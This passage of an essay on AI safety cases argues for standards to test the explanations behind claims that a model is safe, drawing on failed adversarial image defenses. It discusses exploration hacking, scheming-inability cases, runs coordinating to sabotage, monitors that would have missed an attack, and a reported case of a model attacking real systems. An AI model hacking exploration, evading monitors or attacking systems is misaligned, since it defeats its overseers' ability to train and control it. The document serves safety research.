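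The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. This could look like success from outside, because the reward stops rising both when the debaters have found their best strategies and when one of them avoids looking for better ones. PGD's failures were similarly ambiguous, since an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search missed an adversarial example.

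Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the difference. One is to freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. This is close to an adaptive attack, because the opponent trains against a finished strategy. It would need a positive control for the same reason an adaptive attack does. They also recommend building models known to hack exploration, and these could serve as the control.

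The second claim has to be supported indirectly, because people can't check directly whether a superhuman system's answers are true. The sketch compares the debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess each line. Nobody could run this process in practice, but if its answers are mostly true and debate gives the same answers, then the debate's answers are mostly true. A dishonest debater could make the two differ by using a false argument whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate rules this out. It works only if small changes in the probabilities fed into the process don't change the result, and they aren't yet sure how to show that.

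The fourth claim cautiously assumes that every error is as harmful as it could be. To take made-up numbers, suppose each run of the agent has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and effective sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But the error rate is an average, so an agent that made no errors in 99 runs and 100 errors in the next would have the same rate. The sketch therefore requires that runs be unable to coordinate, and it lists as a defeater that they might coordinate anyway because they all use the same model.

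Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They left the evidence box blank for the stability of the imaginary process and for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they call "mostly a hunch." Readers can see at once which steps have no support. Readers of papers on image defenses usually had to work out for themselves that a claim depended on PGD's success.

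### An outside review of a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. To cause such harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that it lacked these abilities. This is an explanation too, because it attributes the model's safety to a lack of specific abilities.

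*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers check the argument's logic, search for doubts about it, called defeaters, and judge whether those that remain are acceptable. They also examine the case's theories, which are general accounts of why a type of argument works.

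The reviewers looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, and both count against DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. But because both were accidents, they don't show how easily a misaligned model could do the same on purpose.

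The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely they would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on the kinds of tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in deployment, because the claim was about what the model could do at all and the tests covered only its behavior on particular tasks.

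The case was also supposed to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable. They also objected that the company would be working to increase situational awareness during those months, because it makes agents more useful.

Some of this criticism is harsh for what may have been a research paper. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. DeepMind had also listed many of the defeaters itself. Even so, the exercise shows that a small team with almost no inside access can find serious gaps in a few months.

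### Testing a system and understanding it

Feakins and colleagues complain more generally that developers of advanced AI base their safety cases on a model having done nothing bad in testing before release. Aircraft engineers base theirs on the decisions they made throughout a plane's design, and tests are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a well-known template that attaches test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument to connect them.

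A test result needs an argument, but the history of image defenses suggests that reasons based on design need testing just as much. PixelDefend and k-winners-take-all each had a clearly identified design decision that was supposed to make the network robust, but the networks were still vulnerable. Aircraft engineers can rely on design reasons because long experience has confirmed the theories behind them. No comparable theory exists yet for how training shapes a language model's behavior.

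Safety cases seldom use evidence about a model's internal workings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies available by August 2025. About 40 of these explicitly use evidence from testing behavior. Only six explicitly use mechanistic evidence, which links a model's internal workings to its behavior, and the review assigns four more to that category by inference. Thirteen make explicit causal or explanatory arguments, but only three of those are among the six with explicit mechanistic evidence. Causal arguments therefore seem more common than direct evidence about mechanisms, though the other ten studies may have good evidence of a different kind, such as accident investigations, and a few of the 112 aren't about AI.

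In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that developers write safety cases too quickly, and increasingly with AI, so a document may look coherent even if nobody understands it. They want decision-makers to state what they understand, what they are taking on trust, and what they don't understand, and to say whether the decision depends on each gap. Decision-makers should also be able to predict how the case would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker, and to come up with plausible defeaters.

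Two of their ideas apply directly to explanations. A "felicitous falsehood" is a simplification that isn't literally true but is close enough to help people understand. The assumption that PGD finds the worst allowed change to a picture is roughly one of these. It was close enough for Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, but the same assumption about a one-step attack was not. "Pathological coherence" means a case holds together only because its authors left out or explained away awkward facts. Verma and Swami did something like this when they presented nearly 40% accuracy at a distortion of 0.5 as a sign of genuine robustness, although no classifier could really be that accurate at that distortion.

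Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether people who pass such tests make better decisions.

### Eight standards

Reviewers could apply the following standards to any explanation that a safety case relies on. Some come from published proposals, and others are inferences from the failures described earlier.

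1. State exactly what the explanation covers. This is an existing proposal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting that no circuit for deception turned up in the parts of the model that someone examined, instead of reporting that none exists. The same care would have limited the claim that a single direction controls refusal to the safety refusals that the researchers had studied.

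2. Make a prediction that rival explanations don't make. This is also an existing proposal, at least in part. Lee and colleagues describe a type of argument in which engineers list several possible causes of a failure and run tests to choose between them. Anthropic first explained Mythos 5's attacks on real systems by saying that the model believed they were simulated. If so, clear evidence that they were real should have stopped it, whereas a reckless model might carry on. The experiment that compared these predictions came after the company had published its explanation.

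3. Intervene on the named mechanism. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much of a behavior disappears when someone disables the supposed cause, how much remains when only that part is active, and whether other behaviors change too. They also recommend disabling random parts of the same size for comparison. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and only 10% after researchers disable a supposed refusal mechanism. If disabling random parts also lowers the rate to 15%, the experiment says little about that mechanism. An intervention would have exposed the five test-time defenses whose underlying models did at least as well without them. The attack must stay equally strong throughout, or the experiment repeats the mistake of removing the blur filter.

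4. Run a positive control for each test. Image researchers have a tool for this in the unit test that plants adversarial examples, and it would have shown that the original attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" was too weak. Requiring such controls throughout a safety case is an inference. A developer who reports that suppressing evaluation awareness changed nothing should first show that the same method exposes a model trained to behave differently in tests.

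5. Give the mechanism to independent attackers. Athalye and colleagues already required that attackers know how a defense works. The need for independence is an inference from what happened next. By 2020, nearly all designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses, yet outsiders still broke all thirteen that they tried. An outside review of the written argument, like the one of DeepMind's case, is useful but doesn't replace an attack on the system.

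6. State how hard people searched. Barez and colleagues want reports on a model's internals to say what fraction of the model they cover, and Carlini and colleagues made a similar demand for attack settings in 2019. A safety case should give the number of steps and restarts, the hours and money spent, and how often the search finds a planted flaw. A reviewer who saw that the attack behind thermometer encoding's 80% accuracy took only seven steps would have had good reason to ask for more.

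7. Include an argument that still stands if the explanation falls. Buhl and colleagues suggest this when they propose combining independent arguments, each of which may have flaws. The record adds a warning about what counts as independent. Anthropic's offline monitors were supposed to be a backup to the model's own judgment, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning.

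8. Retest when attackers improve. Gohar and colleagues already ask for conditions that trigger a new evaluation. Such conditions usually concern changes to the system or to how people use it, although DeepMind's reviewers also mention new information about threats. Treating better attackers as a trigger in their own right is an inference from cases in which the defense stayed the same and the attack improved. In one benchmark, for example, AI agents broke many more defenses after only a few months.

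Standards based on past failures would naturally have caught those failures, but they would mostly have accepted the explanations that survived too, which is a fairer test. Mądry and colleagues stated their perturbation limit, invited outsiders to attack their models, and reported results with more attack steps and restarts. Ordinary training, which leaves out the supposed cause of robustness, produces none, and years of better attacks have barely lowered the accuracy they reported. Randomized smoothing has a proof that covers every attack within its limits, so a positive control matters less for the theorem than for the program that implements it.

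Explanations of what adversarial training changes inside a network would have fared worse under the standards, since researchers have tested them mostly on small networks or by indirect measures. That outcome seems right, and a safety case could still use the measured robustness of an adversarially trained network without relying on any of these explanations.

### How much should a passed test count?

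Some of these standards ask for harder tests, and a simple calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose reviewers give an explanation a 15% chance of being right before they test it. Out of 2,000 explanations like this, 300 would be right and 1,700 wrong. A weak test passes 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, or 285 and 1,020. The chance that an explanation is right after passing is then

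285 / (285 + 1,020) ≈ 22%

A stricter test passes the same 95% of right explanations but only 10% of wrong ones, or 170. Now the chance is

285 / (285 + 170) ≈ 63%

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often right and wrong explanations pass any real test. The starting figure of 15% is not far from the rate among nine image defenses, one of which was robust for the stated reason, but those nine were not a random sample.

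Reviewers who start at 50% would also learn much more from the strict test, which would raise their confidence to 90%, compared with 61% after the weak test.

A failed attack is often a weak test in this sense. For example, PGD would also have failed against the blur filter if the filter had only spoiled the gradients. In a strict test, the predicted result should occur only if the explanation is right.

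Passing a second strict test would raise the 63% to 94%, as long as wrong explanations that pass the first test are no more likely than other wrong explanations to pass the second. About ten weak tests would have the same effect under that condition, but weak tests often share a flaw. Several of the standard checks for gradient masking failed together on the defenses with imbalanced gradients, so passing all of them gave little more evidence than passing one.

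Failing a test is much more informative than passing one. Failing the weak test lowers the probability that an explanation is right from 15% to about 2%, and failing the strict test lowers it to about 1%. A developer who wants to identify wrong explanations with little effort can therefore start with weak tests, as long as nobody treats passing them as strong evidence.

DeepMind's reviewers tried this style of reasoning but chose not to publish numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped too much. The two people who did the exercise found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful." That is a good reason to use the calculation to choose tests, not to approve a model. Even at 63%, there would be more than a one in three chance that the explanation is wrong, so the case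 also needs an argument that doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Are image defenses the wrong comparison?

A developer could object that the poor record of image defenses is weak evidence about explanations of alignment. Image classifiers face an attacker who can search for the single worst input. Many defense papers also came from small teams that needed a positive result, while a large AI company can spend far more on testing. On this view, there is no reason to start as low as 15%.

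The objection to the starting figure is fair. Nobody knows what share of explanations of aligned behavior are right, and the share for image defenses can't simply be used in its place. But the standards depend on the kinds of mistakes people make, not on that share, and several of those mistakes have already appeared in work on language models. Researchers took a model's silence about dangerous knowledge as evidence that unlearning had removed it, and Anthropic took a model's statements as evidence of its beliefs.

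Explanations also need revision when nobody is attacking the model. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck into one. A 2023 paper explained the algorithm that these networks learn. A 2024 paper argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 paper found both incomplete and gave a broader account that covers them. These were careful studies of networks far simpler than a modern language model. An incomplete explanation can still be correct as far as it goes, but a safety case that treated the first one as complete would have been mistaken.

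### Can anyone meet the standards?

It may be impossible to meet all eight standards for today's most capable models. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that a model isn't exploration hacking, and Barez and colleagues say that their full set of tests might require too many resources for large studies. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months and covered only one round of criticism, while the case was meant to last only four months. A company that had to wait for a fully tested explanation might never deploy anything.

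Several of the standards take little work to meet, though. Stating the scope of an explanation or the effort behind a search takes almost no work, and a positive control often takes about as much as the test it checks. Independent attacks and experiments on mechanisms take a lot more. British safety regulation handles such situations by requiring risks to be made "as low as reasonably practicable," which means the person responsible may accept a remaining risk if reducing it further would take resources grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle eases a problem with risk assessment for AI, in which the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite however small its chance.

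When an explanation can't meet the standards, the developer can make a smaller claim. Buhl and colleagues limit their case to settings where a few errors can't do much damage, and keep the agent in a data center with no outside connection. A company could also rely on the limits of a model's abilities for as long as those limits last. METR thought such limits were the main reason the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026.

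A more worrying version of the objection is that if regulators demand a good explanation before every deployment, companies will produce explanations that sound good. Image researchers had a similar incentive because conferences expected a reason for every result. Developers should therefore be free to say in a safety case that nobody knows why a model behaves well, and they should lose less by admitting this than by offering an explanation that later fails.

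### Does a safety case need the cause at all?

If a model behaves well, the reason may not matter. Adversarial training is the best example in favor of this view. Researchers still disagree about what it changes inside a network, but the robustness is real. Developers who need that level of robustness can use an adversarially trained classifier, and they don't have to defend an explanation if they make no claim about why it works.

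This works when the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the system. Adversarially trained networks have a precise threat model, and attackers have spent years searching within it. The situations a language model can meet during long tasks have no comparable limit, so its developer has to give a reason to expect that results from the tested situations will hold in untested ones. The reason could be that the model has good values or that it can't do the harm, and either would be an explanation. Even a developer who says only that the model will continue to behave well is assuming that whatever caused the good behavior in testing will be present in use.

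Showing that failures are rare also takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100 tasks, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. For less than once in a million tasks, the developer needs about three million, and each test has to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues from experience in other industries that tests of behavior alone can't provide enough assurance when a failure could be severe.

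Developers can avoid some of this problem by checking behavior during deployment. In the debate-based sketch, debate and training on the agent's actions continue after release, so the argument needs less extrapolation from the evidence. Developers then don't have to explain why the agent would stay honest without supervision, but they still have to show that the judge can recognize a wrong answer. This approach works only where the company can tolerate discovering a mistake after the agent has made it.
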